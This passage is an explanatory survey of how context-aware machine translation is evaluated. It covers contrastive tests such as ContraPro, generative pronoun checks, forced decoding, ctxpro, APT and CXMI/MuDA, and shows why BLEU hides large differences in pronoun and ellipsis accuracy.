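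Müller and colleagues thought that hand-written sets were too small for confident comparisons and biased by the choice of examples. They extracted theirs automatically from a large collection of film subtitles, using programs for grammatical analysis, coreference resolution and word alignment (matching each word with its translation). They kept a pair of sentences only if it met four conditions:

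- The English has "it" and the German has *er*, *sie* or *es*.
- The alignment program matches these two pronouns with each other.
- The coreference programs link both pronouns to other expressions in the text.
- Those expressions include a noun antecedent in each language, and the two nouns are also aligned.

The German coreference program did not handle *es*, so the researchers relied on the English analysis alone for that pronoun. They then drew 4,000 random examples of each German pronoun from those that remained. Each example has one correct translation and two altered versions, so guessing would score 33%.

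The table shows some of Müller and colleagues' results for models based on recurrent networks, an older design, and on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Only the Transformers' BLEU scores ignore capitalization, so BLEU scores are comparable only within each design.

| System | BLEU, 2017 news | BLEU, 2018 news | BLEU, ContraPro sentences | ContraPro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
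| Recurrent, sentence-level | 23.0 | 33.7 | 19.4 | 44% |
| Recurrent, S-HIER-TO-2 | 23.8 | 34.2 | 19.2 | 55% |
| Recurrent, S-HIER-TO-2 with shared parameters | 24.2 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 60% |
| Transformer, sentence-level | 24.6 | 35.4 | 21.1 | 47% |
| Transformer, context-aware | 25.3 | 36.5 | 21.7 | 49% |

In the best recurrent model, the parts of the network that read the current and previous sentences share word representations. Its accuracy was 16 points higher than the sentence-level system's, while BLEU rose by 1.2 and 0.4 on the news sets and by 0.7 on the ContraPro sentences.

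The gain of 0.7 BLEU is small for a set in which every sentence contains one of the pronouns, but it is about what we would expect from the number of pronouns corrected. A 16-point gain in accuracy means about 1,900 more correct pronouns. If the sentences average ten words and half the words match the reference, that many corrections would add between 0.6 and 1.6 BLEU, depending on how many of the pronouns come first in their sentences. Other changes in the translations can easily cancel a gain of this size. Without the shared parameters, the same model was 11 points more accurate on the pronouns than the sentence-level system, but scored 0.2 BLEU lower on the same sentences.

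By contrast, the context-aware Transformer that Elena Voita and others had designed earlier in 2018 gained 0.7 and 1.1 BLEU on the news sets but only two points of accuracy, so better pronouns can explain very little of its BLEU gain. A developer who relied on the 2018 news set would have concluded that context helped this model far more than the best recurrent one.

BLEU and accuracy can also rise together. In *Contrastive Learning for Context-aware Neural Machine Translation Using Coreference Information* (2021), the accuracy of models trained on subtitles ranged from 48.4% on ContraPro without context to 60.5% with the best method, while BLEU on the same sentences rose from 29.6 to 33.6. That four-point gain is larger than expected from pronouns alone, so the better model probably improved on other words too.

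In other cases BLEU barely changes. In *Encoding Sentence Position in Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation with Concatenation*, Lupo, Dinarelli and Besacier (2023) trained a Transformer on subtitles of TED talks to translate four sentences at a time. Its accuracy on ContraPro was 72.1%, compared with 43.6% for a sentence-level version, but its BLEU score on the talks was 29.5, compared with 29.6.

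### Which pronouns improved

Nearly all of the gain that Müller and colleagues measured came from the two rarer pronouns, *sie* and *er*. The sentence-level recurrent system was right on 31% of the items that needed *sie* and 17% of those that needed *er*, while the best context-aware model was right on 48% and 45%. On items that needed *es*, accuracy rose only from 85% to 87%. The context-aware model was still wrong on more than half of the *sie* and *er* items.

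The distance to the antecedent matters too:

| Position of the antecedent | Items | Sentence-level | Best context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 2,400 | 57% | 65% |
| One sentence earlier | 7,075 | 38% | 58% |
| Two sentences earlier | 1,510 | 47% | 55% |
| Three sentences earlier | 573 | 52% | 55% |
| Further back | 442 | 67% | 75% |

The gain is largest, at 20 points, where the antecedent is in the one earlier sentence included in the model's input. This is good evidence that the model used the context, since a general improvement in quality should not be concentrated in those cases.

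In the table, the sentence-level system seems to get better as the antecedent gets further away, even though its input includes no earlier sentences. This is because 331 of the 442 most distant items need *es*, which the system tends to choose anyway.

The context-aware model also improved on pronouns whose antecedents were outside its context window. Müller and colleagues attribute this to chains of pronouns. For example, one character asks "What's with the door?", the reply is "It won't open", and the next line is "Is it locked?" The door is mentioned two sentences before the last line, but the German for the middle sentence already contains *sie*, and the model can copy its gender.

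### Politeness, omitted words and names

Voita and colleagues built contrastive tests for the most common problems they had found in the 7% of Russian subtitle pairs where each subtitle was good on its own but the two were wrong together. In two thirds of the deixis errors, the system had mixed the formal and informal words for "you", so their 3,000 deixis items test politeness. Each item has a consistently formal version and an informal one, and the wrong translation switches to the other form in the last sentence. Because both versions are tested, a sentence-level system must again score 50%.

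The lexical cohesion test uses 2,000 items with names. In a blog post about the work, Voita (2019) gives the example of "Fran", which has three possible Russian spellings. The model has to prefer the spelling used in the earlier sentences.

Two sets of 500 items test ellipsis. In one, the English sentence omits a verb that determines the ending of a Russian noun, as when the whole line is "My sister". In the other, the model must find the Russian verb that "did" or "do" stands for, and the wrong versions contain other common translations of "do". All the wrong versions are plausible translations of the sentence by itself.

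In their system, CADec ("context-aware decoder"), a sentence-level model writes a draft, and a second network revises it using up to three earlier sentences and their translations. They compared CADec with the sentence-level model alone and with a model that joins the sentences together.

| System | BLEU | Politeness | Names | Noun endings | Omitted verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level | 32.40 | 50.0% | 45.9% | 53.0% | 28.4% |
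| Joined sentences | 31.56 | 83.5% | 47.5% | 76.2% | 76.6% |
| CADec | 32.38 | 81.6% | 58.1% | 72.2% | 80.0% |

CADec and the sentence-level model differ by only 0.02 BLEU, but by 12 to 52 points on the four tests. The model with joined sentences lost 0.84 BLEU, so anyone choosing by BLEU would have rejected it, although it was the most accurate on politeness and noun endings.

Voita and colleagues also trained four versions of CADec, varying how often the training used deliberately damaged drafts. BLEU stayed between 32.31 and 32.45. Accuracy on names rose from 48.7% with no damaged drafts to 65.0% with the most, while accuracy on politeness fell from 84.1% to 80.0%. BLEU doesn't help a developer choose between these versions, and averaging the contrastive test scores would hide the trade-off between names and politeness.

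BLEU can also lead developers to stop training too early. CADec's BLEU score levelled off after about 40,000 training batches, but its accuracy on names kept improving.

### Balanced classes

The test sets contain equal numbers of pronouns of each gender, so that a model cannot do well by always choosing the most common one. Ordinary text is much less balanced, so these accuracies do not estimate how often a reader would see a wrong pronoun.

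Among the cases in Müller and colleagues' training data where "it" became *es*, *sie* or *er*, about 70% were *es*, 18% *sie* and 12% *er*. If ContraPro had these proportions, the sentence-level recurrent system would score about 67% instead of 44%, and the best model about 75% instead of 60%, so the gain would be 8 points instead of 16. The gain on ordinary text is probably between these two figures, because the count for *es* includes sentences such as "it is raining", in which the pronoun has no antecedent.

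Bawden and colleagues' sentence-level system was bound to score 50% overall on their balanced test set, but it scored 80% on masculine pronouns and 20% on feminine ones. Results for each class are therefore worth reporting even when the set is balanced.

### Right answers by shortcut

A model may also choose the right pronoun without working out what it refers to. In *ContraCAT*, Stojanovski, Krojer and colleagues (2020) tested this by changing the context in ways that should not affect the difficulty of the task. A Transformer that read one previous sentence scored 75.4% on ContraPro, but adding the phrase "it is true" to that previous sentence lowered its accuracy to about 64%.

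In one subset of items, they added a possessive to the antecedent, for example changing "the voice" to "Maria's voice", and accuracy fell from 73% to 58%. In another, they replaced the German antecedent with a synonym of a different gender, such as *Gardine* for *Vorhang* (both mean "curtain"), and changed the correct pronoun to match. This lowered accuracy from 70% to 64%, although some of the synonyms were poor.

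None of these changes lowered the model's score to the 46% that the sentence-level system got on the full set, so the model was using the context, but not reliably. To find out how it used the context, Stojanovski and colleagues generated simple sentences from templates, each testing one step in understanding a pronoun.

The model was usually right about the gender of nouns. After "I saw a cat", it chose the correct German pronoun for "It was big" 94% of the time, with some 2,000 different nouns in place of "cat". It did badly when it had to choose between two antecedents. In "The cat and the actress were happy. However it was happier", "it" can refer only to the cat, but the model always chose the neuter *es*. In "The cat ate the cookie. It was hungry", common sense is enough to identify the cat. The model was right in 56% of such cases, and picking one of the two nouns at random would give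 50%. It scored 47% when the second sentence repeated words from the first, as when a cat eats an apple while an owl drinks water, and the next sentence is "It ate the apple quickly".

Their next experiment casts more doubt on ContraPro as a measure of coreference. They took training examples where the antecedent of "it" was missing from both the current and the previous sentence, and added copies with the other two German pronouns. Because nothing in these examples shows which pronoun is right, they cannot teach a model to find antecedents and can only weaken its bias toward *es*.

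After this extra training, accuracy on ContraPro rose by ten points, to 85.3%, and BLEU on the same sentences rose from 31.5 to 32.2. Scores on the templates that required choosing an antecedent rose by at most four points, except on the template with people and animals, where the model defaulted to *es* less often.

The training also made the model worse in a way that ContraPro could not detect. In "The cat ate the carrot. It came as a surprise", the pronoun refers to the event and has to be translated as *es*. The model's accuracy on such sentences fell from 96% to 46%. ContraPro includes only pronouns with noun antecedents, so a model loses few points there for choosing *es* too rarely.

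Some of the gains on ContraPro in other studies may likewise reflect a weaker preference for *es*. But a changed preference cannot explain all of them, because a model that favours the three pronouns equally and ignores the context would still score only about 33% where the antecedent is in another sentence. In Bawden and colleagues' blocks it would stay at exactly 50%, which is a good reason to use such blocks even though they take longer to write.

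### Context that the model did not write

In a contrastive test, the translated context comes from a human translator. A system in use relies on its own translation of the earlier sentences, which may contain errors. Müller and colleagues did not determine how much this difference matters.

In half of the items in Bawden and colleagues' blocks, the antecedent has a strange or wrong translation, such as "spiders" for "flies". S-HIER-TO-2 scored 77% on the normal items and 68% on the strange ones, so errors in the context probably make the pronoun harder to choose, even when the gender of the noun is clear. People also wrote the rest of the scored sentence, and a model that scores the right version higher may still produce the wrong pronoun in its own translation.

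### Models that do not reveal their probabilities

Contrastive scoring requires the probability that a model assigns to a given text. Researchers can get this from a model they run themselves, but many companies that sell access to language models do not provide it. The method is therefore now used mainly with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For example, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) applied ContraPro and similar tests to four such models, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, to find which attention heads, the components that pass information between words, help a model choose correctly.

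For other models, evaluators can show both translations and ask which is right. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025) tested 12 language models this way on the items by Bawden and colleagues. The researchers used half of the items to develop their instructions and the other half for the final test. OpenAI's GPT-4o, told to reason step by step, chose the right pronoun in 97% of the final items. The best earlier result they cite, from 2022, was 83%. When scores are this high, the 200 items show little about which of two good models is better.

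A model's answers can depend on how the evaluator asks. Ataee and colleagues presented each pair in both orders. With detailed instructions but no request to reason, GPT-4o averaged 80% accuracy on the development items, with about 98% in one order and about 62% in the other. Asking it to reason step by step almost removed the difference. But with the same request, GPT-4's accuracy on the final pronoun items fell from 94% to 88%.

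A question of this kind also differs from a probability in that it tests whether the model can analyse two translations, and a model can be bad at this and still translate well. *Document-Level Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 was much better than its predecessors at translating whole documents but that it "struggles with discerning subtle distinctions for ranking". Conversely, a model that correctly explains why *la* must follow *mouches* may not use that reasoning when asked only for a translation.

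## Checking what the model writes, not only what it prefers

A model that passes a contrastive test may still write the wrong pronoun, because the test compares a few prepared sentences that the model might never have written. An evaluator therefore also has to let the model translate the passage and check the pronoun in the output.

### Comparing sentences that the model would not write

Vamvas and Sennrich showed how misleading these comparisons can be by testing two hypotheses they had good reason to think false. One was that English–German models often replace nouns with *Ding* ("thing"), as people do in casual speech. The other was that the models use the genitive after prepositions that need the dative, an error people make when they try too hard to sound correct. Both errors are very rare in the models' actual translations.

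They made contrastive pairs from human translations in the usual way and tested large Transformers and smaller "distilled" models, which learn from a larger model's output. The distilled models preferred the wrong version in about 5% of the *Ding* pairs and 9% of the genitive pairs. Anyone who saw only these results would conclude that the models make both errors fairly often.

One of the source sentences was "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment." A distilled model translated "committee" as *Ausschuss* and "appointment" as *Ernennung*. It scored this translation at −0.09, a typical probability of 91% for each word or piece of a word. The human translator had chosen *Gremium* and *Personalie*, which the model scored at −3.61, or about 3% per piece. The nonsensical version with *Ding* in place of *Personalie* scored −2.34, or about 10%. The test counts an error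 because the nonsensical version scored higher than the human one, but both are so improbable that the model would write neither.

Vamvas and Sennrich measured this problem by averaging the difference between a model's score for its own translation and its score for whichever prepared version it prefers. On the *Ding* pairs, the difference was 2.5 for the distilled models. It fell to 0.7 when the researchers made the pairs from the output of commercial translation systems, and the models then preferred *Ding* in only 1.3% of cases. They therefore recommend machine-written pairs for predicting what a model will write. However, machine translations often avoid the difficult construction, which makes the test set smaller. The genitive test shrank from 3,404 pairs to 635.

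In these experiments, models failed items about errors they rarely make. On pronouns, a model can instead pass items about errors it makes very often. One likely reason is that ContraPro gives the model a human translation of the earlier sentences, which it would not have in actual use.

### Looking for the pronoun in the output

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt turned ContraPro and similar sets into generative tests, which check whether the model's own translation contains the correct word. For English–German pronouns, the procedure is as follows:

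1. Join the English sentence to the sentences before it, up to a limit of 250 words or pieces of words, and put a special marker between sentences.
2. Have the system translate the whole passage.
3. Use the marker in the output to isolate the translation of the last sentence.
4. Count the item as correct if that sentence contains the pronoun from the human translation and neither of the other two, ignoring capital letters.

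One item reads "You took the statue out? No, it wasn't there." A good output was *Sie haben die Statue herausgenommen? Nein, sie war nicht da.* A bad one used the same feminine noun, *Statue*, but referred to it with the masculine pronoun *er*. The third step matters here because the good translation begins with *Sie*, the polite word for "you", and a program that searched the whole passage would mistake it for the pronoun that refers to the statue.

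Post and Junczys-Dowmunt trained several systems with the same design on the same data, but varied which part of the data supplied passages of several sentences. One part was parallel data, which consists of web texts and their existing translations. The other was back-translated data, which the researchers made by collecting German texts and machine-translating them into English, so its German side is mostly original writing.

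| English–German system | BLEU | Contrastive accuracy | Generative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level | 37.2 | 50.0% | 33.2% |
| Context-aware, passages from parallel data | 37.5 | 71.6% | 41.9% |
| Context-aware, passages from both | 37.9 | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| Context-aware, passages from back-translated data | 37.0 | 77.9% | 70.5% |

The last two systems are almost equal on the contrastive test but 22.7 points apart on the generative one, and the system that does worse on the generative test scores 0.9 BLEU higher. By the earlier estimate of noise in BLEU, a difference of about 0.75 is significant on a test set of 2,037 lines, so a developer could have had statistical support for choosing the system with the worse pronouns. The system with the best pronouns also scored 0.2 BLEU lower than the sentence-level system, which got fewer than half as many pronouns right.

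The contrastive accuracy column covers all 12,000 items in ContraPro, while the generative column leaves out the 2,400 whose antecedent is in the same sentence. This explains some of the gap between the columns, but not most of it. The published version, *Evaluation and large-scale training for contextual machine translation* (Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2024), gives both scores for the same items, those with an antecedent outside the sentence. The system trained on passages of both kinds scored 77.0% on the contrastive test and 40.9% on the generative one. The system trained only on passages from back-translated data scored 80.8% and 66.8%.

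The 2023 results also show where the weaker system failed. When the antecedent was in the same sentence, it wrote the right pronoun in 74.3% of cases, compared with 73.2% for the better system. When the antecedent was in an earlier sentence, it was right on 94.3% of the items that needed *es*, but on only 29.9% of those that needed *sie* and 20.7% of those that needed *er*. The better system scored 88.8%, 64.7% and 58.8% on the same items. The weaker system mostly defaulted to *es*, the most common pronoun, as a sentence-level system does.

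Post and Junczys-Dowmunt also gave the sentence-level system several sentences at once, although it had been trained only on single sentences. Its contrastive accuracy rose from 50.0% to 69.0%, close to that of a system trained on parallel passages. They regard this as a warning about contrastive scores, since nobody would use such a system to translate documents. Its generative accuracy also rose, to 46.3%, but they had to estimate where the last sentence began because this system does not produce the marker.

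The differences between scores were even larger for English–French. BLEU fell from 45.6 for the sentence-level system to 43.1 for the context-aware system with the best pronouns, while generative accuracy rose from 22.5% to 77.3%. On the contrastive test, the three context-aware systems all scored between 94.3% and 95.1%.

BLEU does rise with pronoun accuracy when a change improves translation in general. When Post and Junczys-Dowmunt enlarged an English–German model from 146 million to 977 million parameters, BLEU rose from 27.0 to 29.3 and generative accuracy from 58.4% to 69.4%. Pronoun accuracy also rose with more context, up to seven or eight sentences, and the best results required at least one sentence after the pronoun.

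### The same comparison on public data

The systems in the table were trained on Microsoft's private data. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt also trained two systems on public data, the pair with 35.8 BLEU each and contrastive accuracies of 50.8% and 83.4%. On the generative test, the context-aware system scored 64.3% and the sentence-level system scored 23.9% (the latter figure is from the 2024 version), so context raised the share of correct pronouns by about 40 points.

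Some of these figures differ between versions of the work. The 2024 version lists a contrastive accuracy of 56.7% for the sentence-level system instead of 50.8%. The earliest version, *Why are we still translating sentences?* (2023), reports generative accuracies of 35.3% and 62.4%, and BLEU scores of 26.8 and 28.1. The large gain in pronoun accuracy is therefore more dependable than the exact tie in BLEU, although even a 1.3-point BLEU gain would give a reader little idea of a 27-point improvement in accuracy.

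### Continuing a human translation

In forced decoding, the evaluator supplies the beginning of the translation and the model continues from there. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt used it to find out why their systems differed so much on one test and so little on the other. They gave the systems the human German translation of the context and of the current sentence up to the word before the pronoun, and let them write the rest.

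The accuracy of the system trained on passages of both kinds rose from 47.8% to 72.2%, and that of the system trained on parallel passages rose from 41.9% to 67.5%. The best system hardly changed, going from 70.5% to 71.1%. The system trained on both kinds, which had trailed it by 22.7 points, was now slightly ahead. The French results were similar.

So the weaker systems can choose a pronoun that fits its antecedent when a person wrote the preceding German, but they often fail when they generated it themselves. A contrastive test gives every system human-written German, which explains why these systems scored almost the same on it.

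Post and Junczys-Dowmunt suspect that the parallel data is the cause, though they did not investigate it. Much of the translated text on the web was probably produced by sentence-level machine translation. They found an advertisement for a villa in which "It was built by the current owner" had become *Es wurde vom jetzigen Besitzer gebaut*, although *Villa* is feminine and needs *Sie*. A model trained on many such texts might learn to write *es* after German that reads like machine translation and the correct pronoun after German that reads as if a person wrote it. This explanation would fit the forced-decoding results, but the experiment does not test it.

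The problem with *Klinik* and *Krankenhaus* returns in a generative test because the system chooses its own noun. Forced decoding removes the problem by supplying the human translator's noun, so the change in score gives a hint of how serious the problem was. If the best system had often been marked wrong for choosing a different noun, it should have improved noticeably under forced decoding, but it gained only 0.6 points in German and lost 1.6 in French. Differing nouns were probably a minor problem in these subtitles, unless the unfamiliar human text caused new errors that hid the gain.

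### More languages and phenomena

ContraPro covers three German pronouns, and only as subjects. *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production* (Wicks and Post, 2023) introduces ctxpro, a tool that finds test items for five phenomena in seven languages: German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Polish and Russian. Like the work on ContraPro, it uses programs for word alignment and coreference resolution. Handwritten rules then state what the English word, its translation, the antecedent and the antecedent's translation must look like.

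For omitted verbs, the rules keep an example with "do", "will" or "would" only if the human translator did not use that word's direct equivalent. In "you need to know. And now you do", the French has *tu sais* ("you know"), so the example is kept. It would be excluded if the translator had used a form of *faire*, the ordinary word for "do".

Wicks and Post tested their items on DeepL, a commercial system that accepts surrounding text as context. They translated about 10,000 items per phenomenon and language, first without context and then with up to five sentences of it. They counted a translation as correct if the expected word appeared anywhere in the translated sentence.

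| Phenomenon | German | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of the pronoun for "it" | 48.1% → 73.3% | 40.2% → 59.0% | 35.9% → 51.8% |
| Formal or informal "you" | 44.0% → 53.6% | 40.6% → 51.5% | 55.4% → 62.5% |
| Omitted verbs | 7.8% → 40.0% | 1.3% → 32.2% | 5.7% → 49.0% |
| Noun endings after an omitted verb | – | – | 34.6% → 48.3% |
| "He" or "she" against "it", into English | 61.0% → 74.1% | 68.0% → 75.2% | 55.4% → 71.6% |

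Context helped in every case, most of all with omitted verbs, which a system can hardly guess without it. It helped less with "you", partly because ctxpro includes examples of "you" even when the earlier sentences don't show how the speakers address each other, so no system could get all of them right.

The items contain some errors. Wicks and Post checked 100 English–French gender items by hand and found 92 correct, three doubtful and five wrong. Their rules also rejected 5,997 of ContraPro's 12,000 items, including over three quarters of those that need *es*. In many of these, such as "It was your duty", the pronoun does not refer to a noun, although ContraPro was meant to exclude such cases. A system that writes *es* by default gets them right without using context.

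Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2024) used ctxpro and found that progress on one phenomenon need not extend to another. Their best context-aware system raised accuracy on German pronoun gender from 44.4% to 66.0%, but accuracy on omitted German verbs (ellipsis) rose only from 4.7% to 7.5%.

### Results for language models

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Train*, tested Towerbase, a 7-billion-parameter language model for translation, on ctxpro. After training on subtitle passages with up to three earlier sentences, it wrote the expected pronoun in 63.6% of the German gender items, 52.8% of the French, 48.3% of the Russian and 47.9% of the Spanish. On omitted verbs, its scores ranged from 23.7% for French to 40.9% for Russian. Its German gender score falls between DeepL's 48.1% without context and 73.3% with it, though the selections of items differ. Towerbase is far smaller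 than the leading models of 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of what those models can do.

The researchers then replaced some training passages with ones that contained a particular phenomenon. Extra German gender examples raised German gender accuracy by 7.6 points, but raised accuracy on the formal and informal "you" by only 0.6 and on omitted verbs by 1.0. Extra German examples of omitted verbs raised German accuracy on omitted verbs by 12.5 points and on gender by 0.6. They also raised accuracy on omitted verbs in Spanish, French and Russian by 2.5 to 3.3 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

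In a related experiment with a smaller English–German system, extra training examples of a phenomenon raised accuracy on it by up to 30%, while BLEU fell by less than 2%. As in Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's work, the choice of training passages strongly affected particular words but barely changed the overall score.

According to *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), Mohammed and Niculae (2025) tested nine language models and two conventional translation models and found that gains in document-level quality did not carry over to pronoun translation.

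Some recent work has returned to contrastive scoring. For their 2026 study of attention heads, Maka and colleagues converted ctxpro into a contrastive test by replacing the expected word in each human translation with another from the same category. Some replacements are easy to reject because they make the sentence ungrammatical, so the researchers adjusted the number of wrong versions to keep the test difficult. This kind of test is useful for studying how a model uses context internally, but it again leaves evaluators unsure what the model would write.

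### Errors of string matching

Searching a translation for an expected word doesn't show what the word refers to. One ctxpro item is about a box, which needs a feminine pronoun in German, and contains the sentence "But we all found it." The best context-aware system wrote *Aber wir haben sie alle gefunden*, with the expected *sie*. The same German sentence can also mean "But we found them all", so a system that mistook "it" for a plural could have passed too.

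Correct translations can also fail the test. In another item, someone has burned down a temple, and the next sentence is "Burned it to the ground." The expected word is *ihn*, because *Tempel* is masculine. A translation that repeated *den Tempel* would be good German but would count as wrong.

Whether a translation passes can depend on the exact rule. In the temple example, the context-aware system wrote *Sie haben ihn niedergebrannt*, where *Sie* is the polite "you". This passes the 2024 rule, which requires only that the expected word is present. The 2023 rule also requires the other pronouns to be absent. The translation would fail that rule if *sie* and *es* were listed as the wrong words, because the program ignores capitalization and would count *Sie* as *sie*.

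For these reasons, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt advise against reading much into small differences. After looking at samples of the output, they concluded that the large differences were real, and they do not expect matching errors to favour any one system. That assumption is reasonable for systems with the same design and training data, but less safe when one system translates literally and another rephrases freely, because the second will more often use a correct wording that the program does not accept.

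Generative tests are especially likely to reject correct translations of omitted verbs, since a verb usually has more acceptable alternatives than a pronoun. On the Russian items, the system that did best on German pronouns scored 66.0% on the contrastive test but only 28.4% on the generative one. Some of that gap may come from correct synonyms, so the gain over the sentence-level system's 4.6% is more informative than the 28.4% itself.

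A rule that checks only for wrong words has the opposite fault: it accepts outputs that contain no correct word. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) examines MT-GenEval, a test of whether translations give people the right gender. Its official measure counts any output without a word of the wrong gender as correct, so an empty output scores 100%, and the untranslated English text scores between 90.7% and 100%, depending on the language. The paper therefore also reports a strict accuracy, which requires a word of the correct gender. On items where only the previous sentence reveals the gender, strict accuracy averaged 47.0% without context and 67.5% with it.

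## Finding the relevant words in ordinary text and scoring them separately

A test set such as ContraPro shows how a system handles pronouns in selected film subtitles, but someone who translates news or technical manuals will want to know how it handles them in those texts. They often already have source texts and reference translations, so they only need to find the relevant words and score them separately.

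### Comparing pronouns with the reference

The pronoun measure that Hardmeier and Federico devised in 2010, later known as AutoPRF, uses word alignment to find the relevant words. A program links each English pronoun to the corresponding words in the output and in the reference, then counts the matches between the two sets of linked words, clipping the counts as BLEU does. Precision is the number of matches divided by the number of linked words in the output, and recall is the same number divided by the number of linked words in the reference.

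Miculicich Werlen and Popescu-Belis (2017), in *Validation of an Automatic Metric for the Accuracy of Pronoun Translation (APT)*, added some tolerance. APT sorts the English pronouns into six cases. The output and the reference may have the same pronoun, an equivalent one or a different one, or the program may find no translation in the output, in the reference or in either. The score is

APT = Σ wᵢnᵢ / Σ nᵢ

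where nᵢ is the number of pronouns in case i and wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1. Identical pronouns have a weight of 1 and different ones a weight of 0. Equivalent pronouns, such as the French *il* and *ce* in translations of "it is difficult", can have a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1.

Both measures depend on the alignment. When Miculicich Werlen and Popescu-Belis checked 100 pronouns by hand, the alignment program had missed 19 and linked four to the wrong word. They added rules that look for a likely pronoun between the translations of the neighbouring words, which repaired 22 of the 23 errors.

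Across seven English–French systems, APT correlated with human scores for pronouns at 0.993 to 0.999. BLEU's correlation was also high, at 0.976, because systems that translated better overall also translated pronouns better. Without one very poor system, BLEU's correlation fell to 0.902, while APT's hardly changed.

These correlations compare averages for whole systems, and a measure can do well on averages while often misjudging individual pronouns. Guillou and Hardmeier (2018), in *Automatic Reference-Based Evaluation of Pronoun Translation Misses the Point*, give an example showing that the problem with German *Klinik* and *Krankenhaus* also occurs in French. A system that translates "bicycle" as *bicyclette* must then refer to it as *elle*, but APT counts this as wrong if the reference has *vélo* and *il*.

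To find out how often this happens, they asked two native French speakers to judge how eight systems had translated 250 English pronouns. APT disagreed with the judges on 23.7% of 1,994 translations. The judges rejected only 9% of the pronouns that matched the reference, but accepted 46% of those APT counted as wrong. They accepted 166 of 167 translations of "you" meaning people in general, while APT rejected 62.

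The errors also changed the ranking. A rule-based system had an APT score of 43.6%, ahead of two neural systems with 42.4% and 36.4%. But the judges accepted only 47.2% of the rule-based system's pronouns, compared with 61.6% and 57.6% for the neural systems. A system loses more points under APT when its wording differs more from the reference, which may explain the neural systems' lower scores.

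Guillou and Hardmeier recommend accepting exact matches automatically and having a person check the rest. In their data, that would leave 833 of the 1,994 translations to check by hand, and about 100 wrong pronouns would still be accepted.

Jwalapuram and colleagues tried to avoid fixed lists of pronouns by training a model to score the reference's pronoun above a worse one in the same context. However, *Can Your Context-Aware MT System Pass the DiP Benchmark Tests?* (2020) notes that they did not use the model to rank several systems against each other.

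### Measuring how much a word depends on context

An evaluator who uses AutoPRF or APT has already decided that pronouns matter. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Translation Require Context?*, looked for context-dependent words without deciding beforehand what kind they would be. They started from a quantity called conditional cross-mutual information, or CXMI:

CXMI = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

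X is the source sentence, Y its reference translation and C the context. H is the cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability that a translation model assigns to the reference. CXMI is therefore positive if the context makes the reference more probable on average. Over N sentences, the estimate is

CXMI ≈ (1/N) × Σ log [q(y | x, C) / q(y | x)]

Both probabilities come from a single model, trained with a context that varies from zero to three earlier sentences. If they came from two models, the difference between the probabilities might be due to training rather than context.

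CXMI describes a whole corpus. For a single word yᵢ, Fernandes and colleagues defined the pointwise version, P-CXMI:

P-CXMI = log [q(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x, C) / q(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x)]

Suppose a model translates the sentence about the European Central Bank and bitcoin. It gives *Sie* a probability of 0.10 without the earlier sentence and 0.60 with it. The P-CXMI of *Sie* is the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.10, or 1.79. If the probability of the next word, *beschreibt* ("describes"), rises only from 0.80 to 0.82, that word's P-CXMI is 0.02. A negative value would mean that the context made the correct word less probable.

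The example also shows why an average hides such words. If the sentence has ten words and context affects only the pronoun, the sentence's average is 0.18. If only one sentence in 50 contains a pronoun like this, the average for the text is about 0.004. Fernandes and colleagues found an average of 0.005 over all words in the German data they analysed.

The researchers used transcripts of TED talks in English and their translations into 14 languages. They trained a small Transformer for each language, with earlier sentences of the translation as context. They then looked for high P-CXMI values by part of speech, by vocabulary item and in individual sentences. In Russian, for example, singular pronouns for "you" averaged 0.412, compared with 0.015 for all words. They sorted these cases by hand into five phenomena. Earlier researchers had studied four of them: pronoun choice, lexical cohesion,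 ellipsis and formality, which in Japanese and Korean includes special polite words and titles.

The fifth was verb form. Spanish has several past forms where English has one simple past. In a talk about Louis XIV, the "made" in "They made his silly outfits" is translated as *hacían* to match *tenía* ("had") in the sentence before it.

The researchers knew of no earlier work that studied verb forms as a problem of context in machine translation, which is a good argument for searching this way. But the search can find only the uses of context that the model has learned. A small model given three earlier sentences will miss links to anything before them.

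### Tagging the words by rule

Fernandes and colleagues then wrote a program, MuDA ("multilingual discourse-aware"), that tags words of the five kinds in any source text with a reference translation. It does not calculate P-CXMI. It uses these rules for words in the reference:

- **Pronoun choice:** the word translates an English pronoun that has several possible translations, and a coreference program does not find the antecedent in the same sentence.
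- **Formality:** the word marks a level of formality that has already occurred in the document.
- **Lexical cohesion:** the same pair of English and translated words has already occurred at least three times in earlier sentences.
- **Verb form:** the verb has one of the forms that English does not distinguish, and an earlier verb in the document has the same form.
- **Ellipsis:** a classifier predicts that the English sentence omits something, and the translation contains a noun, verb or pronoun that corresponds to no English word but has occurred before.

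Native speakers of eight languages checked the tags on 50 passages, along with every ellipsis tag. Precision was 88% to 100% for the first four kinds of tag, but for ellipsis it ranged from 26% in Korean to 78% in Chinese. Most false ellipsis tags came from free translations, where the alignment program could not match every word.

The table gives the number of tags per 100 sentences, calculated from the counts for 3,385 sentences. A dash means MuDA has no such tag for that language.

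| Language | Pronouns | Formality | Verb form | Lexical cohesion | Ellipsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 12 | 30 | – | 40 | 0.6 |
| French | 47 | 25 | 57 | 47 | 1.4 |
| Spanish | 7 | 3 | 12 | 44 | 0.4 |
| Russian | – | 14 | 62 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Japanese | 7 | 98 | – | 29 | 2.8 |

(The published table has the headings for lexical cohesion and ellipsis the other way round. This must be a mistake, since the paper also states that only 4.5% of the English sentences contain a detected ellipsis.)

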